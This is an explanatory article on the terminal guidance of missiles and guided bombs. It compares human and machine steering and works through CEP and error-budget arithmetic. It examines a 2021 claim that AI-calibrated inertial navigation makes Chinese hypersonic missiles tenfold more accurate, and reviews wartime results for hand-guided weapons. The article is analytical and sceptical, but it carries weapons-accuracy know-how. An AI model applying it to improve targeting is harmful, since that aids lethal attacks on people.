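# Taking humans out of the terminal guidance of missiles: accuracy claims and objections

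## What is terminal guidance, and where can a human act in it?

Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon onto its target in the last part of its flight, usually using a sensor on board. Missiles, guided bombs, torpedoes and small attack drones all use some form of it. A computer steers most of these weapons, but some are steered by a person watching the target through a sight or camera. Some researchers, armed forces and manufacturers say that weapons hit more accurately when the machine alone controls this last phase. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the weapon, what the person did before the machine took over, and how they define accuracy.

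### One missile from launch to impact

The Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, is in effect a small jet aircraft with a warhead and no pilot. Work on its mission starts long before launch. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a mapping agency supplies the data, planners select the target, and the fire control system on the ship or submarine prepares the missile. In the launch phase, which engineers usually call boost, a solid-fuel booster brings the missile up to flying speed.

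The jet engine takes over for the midcourse phase, which covers most of the distance and can last hours. Throughout this phase, the missile must estimate its own position. Inertial navigation does this by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, but small measurement errors add up too, so the estimate drifts. Terrain matching corrects the drift. A radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground below, and the computer compares that profile with a stored map. Later versions also use GPS.

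Close to the target, the land-attack missile adds scene matching, which compares the ground below with images in its memory. The reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* gives higher accuracy in the terminal phase as the reason. The missile makes its last planned manoeuvre and flies into the aim point without anyone having steered it at any stage.

*Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010) is an overview of homing missiles from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Palumbo notes that every precision-guided missile has a terminal phase, and that some short-range missiles home on the target all the way from the launcher. For the interceptors he mainly discusses, the terminal phase begins between tens of seconds and a few seconds before impact. It is meant to remove the errors left by the earlier phases.

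In its terminal phase, the land-attack Tomahawk works out its own position very precisely and flies to a set of coordinates, without looking for the target. The anti-ship version, which the US Navy retired in the 1990s, had to detect a ship and lock on to it, because a ship moves. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), makes the same distinction for guided weapons in general. Some go to a place, and others go to an object that gives off or reflects a recognisable signal. A target-seeking weapon carries a seeker, the sensor in the nose that finds and follows the target, which a place-seeking weapon can do without.

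Engineers divide the work done on board a missile into navigation, guidance and flight control. Navigation establishes where the missile is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. Guidance determines where it should go next. In a homing missile, a filter estimates the target's position and motion from noisy seeker readings, and a rule called the guidance law converts that estimate into a commanded acceleration. According to Palumbo, one of the oldest and most common of these laws is proportional navigation, which is a guidance law despite its name. The missile turns in proportion to how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating. If that line holds its direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. For flight control, an autopilot moves the fins or redirects the thrust to make the turn and keep the missile stable.

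A person who "steers" a weapon takes over some or all of the guidance. Onboard electronics still do most of the flight control, even in a remotely piloted drone.

### Four things a person can do

A human can choose a missile's target before launch. During flight, a human can steer the missile, confirm or change its target, or stop the attack. People arguing about "the human in the loop" often don't distinguish between these actions, and weapons differ a lot in which of them they allow.

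For a place-seeking weapon, somebody chooses the target by entering coordinates. The choice can be less direct when the missile has a seeker. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has no picture of the target, only radar data, identification signals and a general sense of the situation. If the missile uses lock-on after launch, it carries no data on that particular aircraft. It flies to a point, switches on its seeker and homes on whatever fits its parameters. The pilot's choice therefore determines the target only if the intended aircraft are the only ones in the seeker's view at that moment, which the pilot's tactics and procedures have to ensure.

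Common weapon types differ most in how they are steered. In a ballistic missile such as the US Minuteman III, a computer steers while the rocket motors burn and while the upper stage releases its payload. The warheads then fall without further correction by a person or a machine. A cruise missile steers itself the whole way. A wire-guided anti-tank missile is the classic case of human terminal guidance, but even there the work is often shared. Usually the gunner keeps a sight on the tank while the launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends corrections down a thin wire that unspools behind it. In older models the gunner flew the missile with a joystick. The pilot of a first-person-view drone, a small attack drone flown by its camera picture, does more of the guidance than any other operator described here. That is changing, and CEPA, a think tank, describes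 drones and loitering munitions in the war in Ukraine that use computer vision to lock on to a target.

To confirm or change the target in flight, an operator needs a data link, which is a radio, wire or fibre connection to the weapon. Operators of the Block IV Tomahawk can change its target but cannot steer it. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), the Navy's official page on the missile, they can redirect this version, in service since 2004, by satellite to any of 15 alternate targets in its memory or to any GPS coordinates. It can also circle over an area while they wait for a target to appear.

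Controllers may have a link to a missile but lack the information to use it well. Scharre and Horowitz point out that when a missile flies for several hours, its controllers may have no detailed, current view of the target just before impact. They rely instead on what the target is and how likely civilians are to be near it.

Stopping an attack also requires a link, as well as somewhere harmless for the weapon to go. A gunner guiding a missile by wire can steer it into the ground, and a drone pilot can turn the drone away. Operators of most homing missiles can do neither. CNAS (2023) gives the AIM-120 air-to-air missile and the Harpoon anti-ship missile as examples of weapons that operators generally cannot recall after firing. The ability to abort a projectile in flight is recent, since no one could recall an arrow or a shell.

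| Weapon | Choose target before launch | Steer | Confirm or change target in flight | Stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Yes | No | Normally no | Normally no |
| Cruise missile | Yes | No, with few exceptions | Only with a data link | Only with a data link |
| Wire-guided anti-tank missile | Yes | Yes, until impact | Yes, within the gunner's view | Yes, by steering away |
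| Piloted attack drone | Yes, or during the flight | Yes, while the link holds | Yes, while the link holds | Yes, while the link holds |

The steering column matters for any claim about "removing" the human, because most long-range missiles have never had a human steering them. The exceptions are a few air-launched types that send their camera picture back to an aircrew member, who picks the final aim point. Self-steering is also old in shorter-range weapons. CNAS (2021) dates the first combat use of the American Bat, a radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb, to 1945, and that of the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile to 1958. For such weapons there is no earlier period of human steering to compare with, and the question that remains is whether anyone can still change or stop the attack. In anti-tank missiles and small drones, however, machine steering does replace something a person used to do. Self-steering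 alone doesn't make a weapon "autonomous" in US policy, which counts today's precision-guided weapons as semi-autonomous (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

### Three meanings of "accurate"

A weapon can be accurate in three senses. It may have a small miss distance, meaning that it lands close to its aim point. It may have a high hit rate, meaning that a large share of the weapons launched strike the intended target. Or it may strike the right object, the one the attacker meant to destroy and had good reason to think was there.

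A weapon can have a small miss distance when it arrives and still have a low hit rate. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 50 lose their radio link and crash on the way, and the other 50 land within a metre of where their pilots aimed. The miss distance of the drones that arrived is very small, but the hit rate for all 100 is at most 50%. A computer that took over whenever the link failed could greatly raise the hit rate without steering any better than the pilots. An engineer might report this as a gain in reliability, while a manufacturer might well report it as a gain in accuracy.

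The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows that a small miss distance does not guarantee that a weapon strikes the right object. American aircraft hit the building with precision-guided weapons. Pickering (1999) maintained in the official US explanation to the Chinese government, *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering*, that no one at any stage had realised the bombs were aimed at the embassy. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply directorate, which the Los Angeles Times article *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* placed several hundred yards away. The Deputy Defense Secretary, Hamre (1999), told Congress that the military had a legitimate target but had it "located in the wrong building". On that account, better steering would not have prevented the mistake.

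Miss distance is the easiest of the three to put a number on, and the usual number is the circular error probable, or CEP: the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the formula that links it to the chance of landing within any other radius R of the target:

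P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, as the definition requires. If R is 10 metres, roughly what an attacker might need against a small building, a CEP of 100 metres gives an exponent of 0.01 and a chance of about 0.7%. At a CEP of 10 metres, the chance is 50%.

That is a tenfold improvement in CEP and a seventyfold improvement in the chance of a hit, but the relation isn't constant. Reducing the CEP from 1,000 metres to 100 multiplies the chance by about a hundred and still leaves it under 1%, while going from 10 metres to 1 only doubles it, from 50% to nearly 100%. So the military value of a "tenfold gain in accuracy", which researchers claimed for hypersonic missiles in 2021, can't be judged without knowing the starting CEP and the size of the target. It also depends on the warhead. Palumbo notes that a fragmentation warhead can make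 up for some miss distance, since it need only burst within its lethal radius, whereas an interceptor that destroys by direct collision can tolerate hardly any.

The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and that they centre on the target. Washburn observes that analysts have kept using it where it is at best approximate, for instance where weapons scatter much more along the line of flight than across it. Getting the centring assumption wrong is more dangerous. If every weapon in a salvo receives the same wrong coordinates, the impacts form a tight group in the wrong place. The scatter looks excellent, but firing more weapons at the same point does little to help.

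### Where the miss comes from

The total miss combines errors from different sources. The weapon may be wrong about its own position. The attacker may be wrong about the target's position. And the final steering may fail to bring the weapon to the point it was heading for, because of noisy sensor readings, a slow response or a target that swerves. If these errors are independent and follow the circular pattern above, they combine as squares:

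CEP_total² = CEP_navigation² + CEP_target² + CEP_steering²

Reducing one source of error helps only as far as that source dominates the total. In an invented example, navigation contributes 30 metres of error, target location 10 and steering 5. The total is about 32 metres, and the chance of landing within 10 metres of the target is 6.5%. Perfect steering would reduce the total only to 31.6 metres and raise the chance only to 6.7%. Cutting the navigation error tenfold, to 3 metres, would reduce the total to 11.6 metres and raise the chance to about 40%. The total falls less than threefold because target location is now the largest source of error.

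The main source of error varies with the weapon. For long-range and precision-strike weapons, *Inertial Navigation for Guided Missile Systems* (Bezick, Pue and Patzelt, 2010) describes accurate position at the end of the flight as the navigation system's main objective. Navigation is much less of a problem for satellite-guided bombs. *Precision-Guided Munitions* (Hoehn, 2021), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a reported accuracy of under 3 metres for American guided munitions, and when errors are that small, the quality of the target coordinates begins to matter more. Kromberg's 1999 thesis analyses the target location error in coordinates for bombs of this kind on the AV-8B Harrier jet.

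A seeker measures where the target is relative to the weapon, so errors in their map positions matter little, provided they are small enough for the target to appear in the seeker's field of view. The measurement also improves as the distance shrinks, which is why Palumbo calls homing more accurate than any other form of missile guidance. A drone pilot watching a camera picture gets the same benefit, and can hit a truck without knowing the coordinates of either the truck or the drone. Adding a sensor to a weapon that had none can therefore remove most of its navigation and target-location error, whether a person or a computer uses the picture. Replacing the person with a computer changes much less of the miss, mainly the steering error and the risk of following the wrong object.

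## What did the claim of a tenfold gain for hypersonic weapons rest on?

Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. In October 2021, *China military researchers pinpoint AI for hypersonic weapons accuracy*, by Chen in the South China Morning Post, reported a claim that they could become over ten times more accurate "if control is taken out of human hands and given to a machine". A tenfold gain would be surprising if replacing a person with a computer mainly changes the steering error.

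Chen attributed this to Xian Yong and Li Bangjie of the Rocket Force Engineering University, which belongs to the branch of the Chinese military that operates its land-based missiles. He quoted them as saying that overall positioning accuracy "would increase by one to two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. The phrase "human hands" is Chen's own, as is the statement that the weapon's controllers would have "no idea" how it would behave after launch.

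*China may boost accuracy of its hypersonic weapons via AI technology* (Blinova, 2021) dates the story to 14 October. The article, published five days later by the Russian agency Sputnik, also covered a Financial Times report that China had tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic weapon that summer. China's foreign ministry said the vehicle was a spacecraft. On 20 October the Financial Times reported a second test, according to Arms Control Today's *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (2021). Readers therefore saw a claim about navigation software in the same week as news of real flights, and sometimes in the same article, although nobody had shown that the two were connected.

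The wording also became stronger in the press. Chen had written that accuracy "could be improved". The headline of EurAsian Times' *Powered By ‘On The Fly’ Algo, China Says Its AI-Controlled Hypersonic Missiles* stated that the missiles "can hit targets with 10 times more accuracy" and attributed the claim to China rather than to Chen.

### The paper behind the story

The source is almost certainly a 2022 paper by Xu, Xian and colleagues, *Method for improving the precision of hypersonic vehicle inertial navigation system*, though this is an inference. Xian is the corresponding author and Li is a co-author. Chen named the journal, *Systems Engineering and Electronics*. The method matches his description, and the result matches the figure of "one to two orders of magnitude".

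The date fits less well. Chen wrote in October 2021 that the paper had come out the week before, but the journal gives 1 April 2022 as the date of online publication. The journal received the manuscript on 25 March 2021, so the work already existed when Chen wrote. Journals often release accepted papers before the printed issue, which would explain the gap.

Xu Yajie and his co-authors had published a proposal for correcting accelerometers, but the phrase "PLA missile scientists say" makes it sound like news from a weapons programme. Xu, the first author, was a master's student. That doesn't count against the work, since students do a lot of good engineering research.

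### How a tiny sensor error grows

An accelerometer measures acceleration. To get from there to a position, the missile's computer has to add up the measurements twice, once to find the speed and again to find the distance travelled. Suppose the instrument always reads too high by a small fixed amount b, which engineers call a bias. After a time t, the computed speed is wrong by b × t. The computed position is wrong by roughly:

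error ≈ ½ × b × t²

A bias of 0.0001 g, one ten-thousandth of the acceleration of gravity (about 0.00098 metres per second squared), puts the position off by 5 metres after 100 seconds. After 1,000 seconds it is off by about 490 metres, because the error grows with the square of the time. The computed speed after 1,000 seconds is wrong by less than 1 metre per second, in a vehicle travelling at about 1.5 kilometres per second.

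The error is also proportional to the bias, so removing nine-tenths of the bias reduces the 490 metres to 49. A better estimate of this small bias can therefore make navigation ten times more accurate without a dramatic change in how the missile flies.

None of this is particular to hypersonic weapons. A ship's position error grows quickly once satellite navigation fails, according to *Ship inertial navigation system position correction method based on Bayesian neural network* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024).

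The usual remedy is to keep correcting the estimate with satellite fixes. But the hot, electrically charged gas around a hypersonic vehicle may block the satellite signal in mid-flight. The vehicle must then rely on its own sensors for the rest of the flight, and on whatever data its computer has on their faults.

The manufacturer measures those faults on the ground and stores the corrections in the missile. According to Chen, Xian and Li complain that the stored values become outdated. Assembly, transport and routine maintenance disturb the sensors, and each power-up shifts the hardware a little further from its factory settings. A missile might be stored for years between its last calibration and its launch.

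### What the neural network does

Xu and colleagues propose calibrating a missile's accelerometers early in the flight, while the missile still receives accurate satellite data. The computer compares how the missile really moved with what the accelerometers registered, and a small neural network, a program that fits a flexible curve to examples, learns the relation between the two. After the satellite signal disappears, the computer uses that relation to correct the accelerometers.

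Part of an accelerometer's error grows in proportion to the acceleration, and part grows with its square. Simple averaging would be enough only if the error were a fixed offset. Xu and colleagues argue that existing correction models handle the combination of static and dynamic errors poorly, and that a neural network can fit the whole pattern without anyone having to specify its exact form.

The computer adjusts numbers inside a program that engineers have already written. That program only improves raw accelerometer readings, and doesn't choose a target or a route. Press reports overstated this when they described artificial intelligence writing the weapon's software "on the fly".

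The weakest part of the idea is that the correction works only while the error stays constant, just as a correction to the watch works only while it loses time at the same rate. A missile learns its accelerometers' errors early in the flight and corrects for them later, when the heat, vibration and loads may be quite different. Neural networks are good at handling conditions that fall between their training examples, but often poor at handling conditions outside them. If the bias in the example above changed by half after the learning had ended, even a perfect estimate of the original bias would leave an error of about 245 metres after 1,000 seconds.

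The gyroscopes, which track the direction the missile points, are another source of error. If they drift, the computer's estimate of which way is down becomes wrong, and a little of gravity is counted as sideways acceleration. For a steady drift d, in radians per second, the position error is roughly g × d × t³ ÷ 6, where g is the acceleration of gravity and t is the time in seconds. A drift of 0.01 degrees per hour, typical of a good aircraft system, adds about 80 metres after 1,000 seconds. Xu and colleagues present their network as a model of the accelerometers, so whether the total error stays in the tens of metres must depend partly on how good the gyroscopes are.

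### What the simulation showed

Xu and colleagues compared the method in simulation with two older ways of correcting the sensors. One was affected by the shifts that occur at each power-up, and the other left out the part of the error that grows with the square of the acceleration. The older methods gave position errors of several kilometres and several hundred metres, while the error with the neural network was tens of metres over the same flight time.

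This explains "one to two orders of magnitude". The drop from kilometres to tens of metres is a factor of about a hundred, and the drop from hundreds of metres is a factor of about ten. The size of the gain therefore depends on the baseline, and the hundredfold figure comes from the weaker one. Neither is obviously the right baseline. Engineers have long used a Kalman filter, a statistical method for combining noisy measurements, to estimate sensor biases in flight while satellite fixes are coming in. A missile with such a filter would also enter the blackout with fresh corrections. The most informative comparison would be between the network and a well-tuned filter given the same satellite data, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention one.

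EurAsian Times wrote that the study "reportedly" showed an AI-based system keeping a weapon on track to within about 10 metres, while Xu and colleagues claim tens of metres in their abstract. Washburn's formula from the previous section shows that the difference matters a good deal, if we treat each navigation error as though it were the weapon's whole CEP. The round values of 3,000, 300 and 30 metres were chosen to represent "kilometres", "hundreds of metres" and "tens of metres".

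| Assumed CEP | Chance of landing within 10 m | Chance of landing within 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | below 0.001% | 0.08% |
| 300 m | 0.08% | 7.4% |
| 30 m | 7.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10 m | 50% | nearly 100% |

A weapon with a CEP of 30 metres hits a single building less than one time in ten, compared with half the time for a weapon with a CEP of 10 metres. Against a target 200 metres across, the two are equally good, and reducing the CEP from 300 metres to 30 makes a poor weapon very reliable. If a real missile achieved the simulated gain, the improvement would be worth having, but it wouldn't provide the pinpoint accuracy that the 10-metre figure suggests.

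The table makes the method look better than it is by leaving out errors in target location and steering, which better navigation does not reduce. Xian and Li wrote about "positioning accuracy", meaning how accurately the missile can determine its own position, but the article's opening line referred to the accuracy of the weapon.

### Whose hands?

Xu and colleagues compared one piece of software with two others in a simulation. All three would run without human help from launch to impact, so the experiment could not have shown that a machine guides a missile better than a person does.

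Existing hypersonic weapons also have little human control for the method to remove. A glide vehicle is an unpowered hypersonic weapon that a rocket carries up to speed. Algorithms plan much of a Chinese glide vehicle's manoeuvring before it flies, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*.

On a charitable reading, "human hands" means the hands of factory technicians. Chen explains that technicians install and fine-tune a conventional missile's positioning software at the factory, while the proposed missile's computer would do the fine-tuning itself after launch. The computer would therefore take over work that technicians now finish long before anyone chooses a target. A person would still have to select the target and order the launch.

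The network in the 2021 paper helps the missile estimate its own position during a long flight, which is not terminal guidance. It has no seeker, and it can't detect that a ship has sailed or that the coordinates belong to the wrong building. Chen's *Chinese scientists work on hypersonic missile that can hit moving car* describes another team at the same university working on heat-seeking homing, a separate project with its own problems. The 2021 paper affects the last seconds of flight only indirectly, because a missile with a better estimate of its position arrives closer to the right place, and any terminal guidance it has then starts with a smaller error to remove.

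The paper supports a much narrower claim than the one in the headline. Recalibrating accelerometers in flight may greatly reduce the navigation error of a missile that later loses its satellite signal. This is plausible because the error caused by accelerometer bias grows during flight, so even a modest reduction in bias can make a large difference over a long flight. The evidence for the size of the gain comes from a simulation, and the paper's abstract reports no flight test. The researchers had to choose the pattern of sensor errors in the simulation. If that pattern stays the same throughout the flight, the network's task is easier than it would be in a real missile, where the pattern might change.

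### Software that doesn't exist until after launch

The claim that controllers would have "no idea" overstates the problem if taken literally. The network changes the missile's estimate of its own position, not its target or planned route. If the network works, the missile keeps closer to its plan, and its controllers can predict its behaviour better. They may not be able to watch it during the blackout, but that would also be true with the old software.

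However, the method of Xu and colleagues is difficult to test fully. Engineers normally freeze a version of the navigation software, run it through thousands of simulated flights, connect it to real hardware on the ground, and then load that same version into every missile. Xu's method produces the final version a few minutes after launch, and that version differs by design from one missile to the next. Engineers can test the learning procedure as often as they like, but not the network that will navigate a particular missile, because that network depends on data from a flight that hasn't happened yet.

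The network could fail in several ways. Satellite data might be faulty during the learning phase, and the network would then treat a satellite error as a sensor error and carry it through the rest of the flight. The early flight might be too smooth to show how the accelerometers behave under heavy loads. Or the network might fit the early data well but produce nonsense later. An older correction model can fail too, but usually in ways its designers could have prepared for.

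Test flights provide limited evidence because each one produces a different network, so a success is evidence about the procedure and not about the next missile's software. There are also few flights, and even twenty successes in twenty would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 14%. For ordinary software, ground tests of the identical version make up for some of the missing flights.

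Working out why a missile missed is a field of its own. In *Review of inertial guidance instrumental error separation techniques*, Zhang, Li and Yang (2023) describe separating instrument errors as a key step both in checking that a guidance system behaves in flight as it did on the ground and in judging a missile's accuracy. They add that hypersonic vehicles and newer inertial instruments have created new difficulties. Their review concerns instruments rather than learned software, but a correction unique to each flight would probably make the comparison with ground results even harder.

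A defender of the method could reply that engineers can limit the network's outputs. They know roughly how large an accelerometer's errors can be, so they can let the network adjust the readings within that range and have the missile revert to its factory calibration if a correction falls outside it. They would then need to foresee the worst the network could do, but not exactly what it will learn.

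This is a good reply to the more extreme fears, because a bounded network can't send a missile to another country. But it can still make the missile less accurate. Suppose the limit is 0.0002 g, twice the bias in the earlier example. A wrong correction just inside that limit would produce an error of about 980 metres after 1,000 seconds, twice as large as the error the network was supposed to remove. A tighter limit would reduce the error from a wrong correction, but it would also prevent the network from correcting sensors that had shifted a long way, which need correction most.

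According to EurAsian Times, Xian and Li's team thinks that factory settings could eventually disappear. If they did, a missile whose network had gone wrong would have no reliable settings to fall back on. Bounding is best used as an argument for keeping the old calibration alongside the new one.

One can also object that the problem isn't new. A Kalman filter also computes its corrections in flight, so its final values can't be known before launch either, and armed forces have accepted such filters for decades. But each number in a Kalman filter stands for something an engineer can name, such as the bias of one accelerometer, and the filter keeps a running estimate of its own uncertainty. The numbers inside a neural network usually have no such meaning, which makes the network harder to check. That is a reason to require more evidence for a network than for a filter, but it hardly justifies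 the phrase "no idea".

### Later work, and the missing flight test

The 2021 news story covered one step in a series of studies by the group. Guo, Xian and colleagues (2019), in *Identification Method of SINS Error Parameters Utilizing Artificial Neural Network*, had already used a neural network to estimate the errors of inertial sensors on a hypersonic vehicle, and Guo also co-authored the later paper.

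Other Chinese military researchers have since taken a similar approach. In *SINS/RCNS integrated navigation method based on LSTM algorithm for aerospace vehicle*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) of the National University of Defense Technology also train a network while satellite data are available and use it later, but they combine inertial navigation with observations of starlight bent by the atmosphere. Starlight gives the vehicle an outside reference even without satellites. A network that only corrects accelerometers has no such reference, so any mistake it makes keeps growing until the end of the flight.

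There is much less evidence from real flights. No flight result for the 2021 method appears to be public, but this doesn't prove that the Chinese military never tried it, since armed forces rarely publish the accuracy of their missiles. The only miss distance in the press from that period comes from Asia Times, which relays a report that the hypersonic vehicle China tested in 2021 missed its target by two dozen miles, or nearly 40 kilometres. Nothing public connects that vehicle with Xu's network, and a miss that large could have many causes, but it shows that a real flight can miss by far more than the tens of metres found in simulation.

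In October 2026 North Korea claimed to have flown a missile that used artificial intelligence. Kim Jong Un's sister said that it could change course at low altitude and that there was "no way to avoid" it, according to Anews' *North Koreas Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026). South Korea's military, which tracked the missile for more than 700 kilometres, replied that it could have been intercepted. The two sides disagreed about whether the missile could evade defences, and neither gave a miss distance.

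North Korea's state news agency published the coordinates of the impact to so many decimal places that Hong Min, an analyst at the Korea Institute for National Unification, put their precision at roughly 30 centimetres. That figure describes how precisely the position was reported, not how close the missile came to its target. The impact point of a missile that missed by 500 metres could be reported just as precisely.

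## Do missiles miss by less when no human steers them?

Since 1943, armed forces have used a series of guided weapons in which people did less and less of the steering, and some of the results are public. It is hard to tell from them how much the change in steering affected accuracy, because sensors, motors and targets changed at the same time. The cleanest test would be to fire two versions of one missile, one steered by a person and one by a computer, at the same targets in the same war, but armed forces don't do this.

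### Steering by joystick

In the late summer of 1943, German bombers began attacking Allied ships with two types of guided bomb, the Hs 293 and the Fritz X, which shared one radio-control system. *Fritz X* (Cox, 2018), an official US Navy history, describes the Hs 293 as a rocket-boosted weapon for small or unarmoured ships. The Fritz X weighed over 3,000 pounds and was for armoured ships. According to the National WWII Museum, a crewman in the launching aircraft steered either weapon to its target with a joystick.

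In operational testing, half of these weapons hit. Isegoria's blog post *The Nazi Smart Bombs* relays the historian Martin Bollinger's count of combat results. Of about 470 weapons with working guidance, at most 51 (about 11%) hit a ship or landed close enough to damage one. Bollinger also gives the rate as one in 14 of the weapons launched and one in 24 of those that left a German airfield. The 11% figure is the best of these for judging the steering because it excludes bombs that never left the aircraft and bombs that didn't respond to the joystick.

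*The Accuracy of the AZON Guided Bomb as Affected by Battle Conditions* (Anthony, Walker and DeSocio, 1964), a study for the US Army, quotes figures showing that errors grew 6.6-fold for the Fritz X and 2.3-fold for the Hs 293 between training and combat. These figures fit Bollinger's account reasonably well. The comparison assumes that only errors in one direction matter, which is roughly how Anthony and colleagues treat these attacks, and that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the ship. A weapon that hits half the time in testing would then hit about 23% of the time if its errors grew 2.3-fold and about 8% if they grew 6.6-fold, a range that includes Bollinger's 11%.

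From 1963 the Soviet army gave much the same job to soldiers on the ground. The gunner of a 9M14 Malyutka, the anti-tank missile that NATO called Sagger, watched both the missile and the tank and steered the missile with a small joystick that sent commands down a wire. Early estimates of its hit rate ranged from 60% to 90%, but in practice it was between 2% and 25% in poor conditions or with an unskilled gunner.

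A Sagger missile took up to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range of 3 kilometres, and the gunner had to concentrate throughout. South Vietnamese tank crews first met the missile in April 1972 and soon learned to fire everything they had at the launch position, which made the gunner flinch and lose control. Israeli forces used artillery in the same way in 1973. The gunner could take cover, but the joystick's cable kept him within 15 metres of the launcher.

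Some gunners seem to have done far better than this. Vietnamese accounts credit one of them, Dao Van Tien, with 130 hits from 134 missiles. That is a wartime claim by his own side, and about half of the 79 targets he is said to have destroyed were bunkers and howitzers, which don't take evasive action. If the claim is even roughly right, a skilled gunner can steer a missile by hand very accurately. But the results depend heavily on the gunner and what is happening around him.

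### What happened under fire

The AZON was an American 1,000-pound bomb with a radio-controlled tail and a bright flare. The bombardier could steer it left or right but could not change how far forward it landed, so it suited long, narrow targets such as railway bridges. He watched the flare with the naked eye and tried to keep it in line with the track. Anthony and colleagues chose it because the task was so simple. They also had films of some of the drops.

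In training, half of the bombs landed within about 0.15% of the release height to either side of the line, or 22 feet for a bomb dropped from 15,000 feet. In combat, the results varied with the opposition. In Burma, where opposition was slight, crews scored 50 hits with 361 AZONs, or one for every 7.2 bombs, compared with one for every 12.5 ordinary bombs in the same campaign. The real advantage of guidance was probably larger, because enemy fire had weakened enough for some crews to drop ordinary bombs from as low as 1,000 feet.

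The worst results came in Italy in May 1944, when crews dropping AZON guided bombs attacked the Avisio viaduct along a gorge lined with 88-millimetre guns, while German fighters attacked them. Their sideways errors were more than 18 times as large as in training. For ordinary bombs, errors under these conditions were 4.2 times as large as in training. The guided bombs did worse than the same load of unguided ones would have done.

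Anthony and colleagues expected the film to show frightened men overcorrecting, with the bombs weaving widely from side to side. It showed no weaving and hardly any sign of steering. They considered several explanations, including that the radio had failed in every bomb or that the crews had stopped trusting unreliable equipment. They thought it most likely that each bombardier gave his bomb one or two long bursts of control early in its fall and then let the pilot take evasive action. To steer to the end, AZON crews had to hold the bombing run about thirty seconds longer than other crews, and they resented it.

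They call this pure speculation, because they couldn't find any of the bombardiers to ask. They also blame part of the result on a direction of attack that didn't suit the weapon. Even if that doubled the error, a ninefold increase remains, which they think may well be due to combat stress.

If this account of Avisio is right, the main problem was that the bombardiers stopped steering under fire, for sensible reasons, rather than that they steered badly. The flinching Sagger gunner is a similar case. Much of a self-steering weapon's advantage in combat would then come from letting its crew turn away or take cover, even if it steered no better than a calm person on a test range. This would also explain why hand-steered weapons did so well in range tests. It can't be the whole explanation, though. In one Burma attack, the films show bombardiers steering as smoothly as in training but missing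 by much more, because the bridges had no straight approach to line the bombs up with.

### A quarter of a second

Even a calm operator needs a few tenths of a second to notice an error, decide what to do and move a hand. The AZON bomb tests allow a rough check on that figure. When a bomb wove from side to side, the quickest full weave took about 4 seconds and needed four commands (left, centre, right, centre). The rudder took 0.7 seconds to carry out each command, or 2.8 seconds for all four. That leaves about 1.2 seconds for the bombardier, or 0.3 seconds per command.

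Suppose a truck crosses in front of a gunner at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, and the gunner takes 0.25 seconds to react:

10 m/s × 0.25 s = 2.5 m

A truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in the quarter of a second a gunner takes to react. An automatic tracker with a delay of 0.02 seconds, a modest figure invented for illustration, would be 0.2 metres behind. If the truck holds its speed, the gunner soon learns to keep pace with it and the error disappears. The error returns whenever the truck brakes or turns, and if that happens in the last quarter of a second, the gunner has no time to correct it. With a 2.5-metre error, a missile aimed at the middle of a tank's side would probably still hit the tank, but one aimed at a motorcycle would miss.

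Overcorrection usually does more harm. Suppose the missile is left of the line and the gunner steers it right. It crosses the line moving sideways at 4 metres per second. By the time he reacts, it is 1 metre past. If the missile takes another 0.7 seconds to respond, as the AZON did, it is nearly 4 metres past before the new command takes effect, and he has to steer it back from the right.

With enough delay, the corrections make the weaving worse, because a correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the missile in the direction it is already going. Leaving aside the missile's own lag, this happens to a person with a delay of 0.25 seconds when the swings last half a second, so a person can safely make only gentle corrections. With a computer whose delay is 0.02 seconds, it happens only when the swings last 0.04 seconds, so the computer can correct much harder and more often without starting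 a weave.

Stress makes the effect of delay worse. In a laboratory test that Anthony and colleagues describe, the operator had to keep a spot of light centred on a screen while repeating aloud words played through earphones at three per second. The extra task did little harm when the controls responded immediately, but with a one-second lag both the tracking and the repetition became much worse. The published traces come from a single operator, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the test suggests that hand-steered weapons that respond slowly will lose the most accuracy in battle.

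A computer can't fix everything in this chain. In the AZON, the bomb's own delay was more than twice the bombardier's, and even a perfect automatic pilot would still have faced a 0.7-second delay from the rudder. A computer can also make a missile weave if it reacts to every fluctuation in a noisy sensor's readings.

### Leaving the gunner only the sight

With the American TOW anti-tank missile, in service since 1970, the gunner only keeps his sight on the tank while the launcher steers the missile. He no longer has to judge where the missile is or guess how it will respond to a joystick. But if the tank turns suddenly and his crosshairs fall 2.5 metres behind, the computer will accurately steer the missile to a point 2.5 metres behind where he meant to hit.

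This kind of guidance also leaves the gunner in danger, because he has to keep the sight steady until impact. Two decades after TOW entered service, the US Army was still interested in how its gunners coped with pressure. *Stress Evaluation for the TOW Accuracy Study* (Hudgens, Malto and colleagues, 1991) examined stress in soldiers during live firing.

The Sagger comes close to the two-version experiment. In 1969 the Soviet army introduced a version with semi-automatic guidance for vehicles and helicopters, which was much easier to use. Soviet designers had already turned toward semi-automatic guidance because an older hand-steered missile, the Shmel, had poor accuracy in combat. Their choices show that they thought hand steering was the problem, but not how many more hits the change produced.

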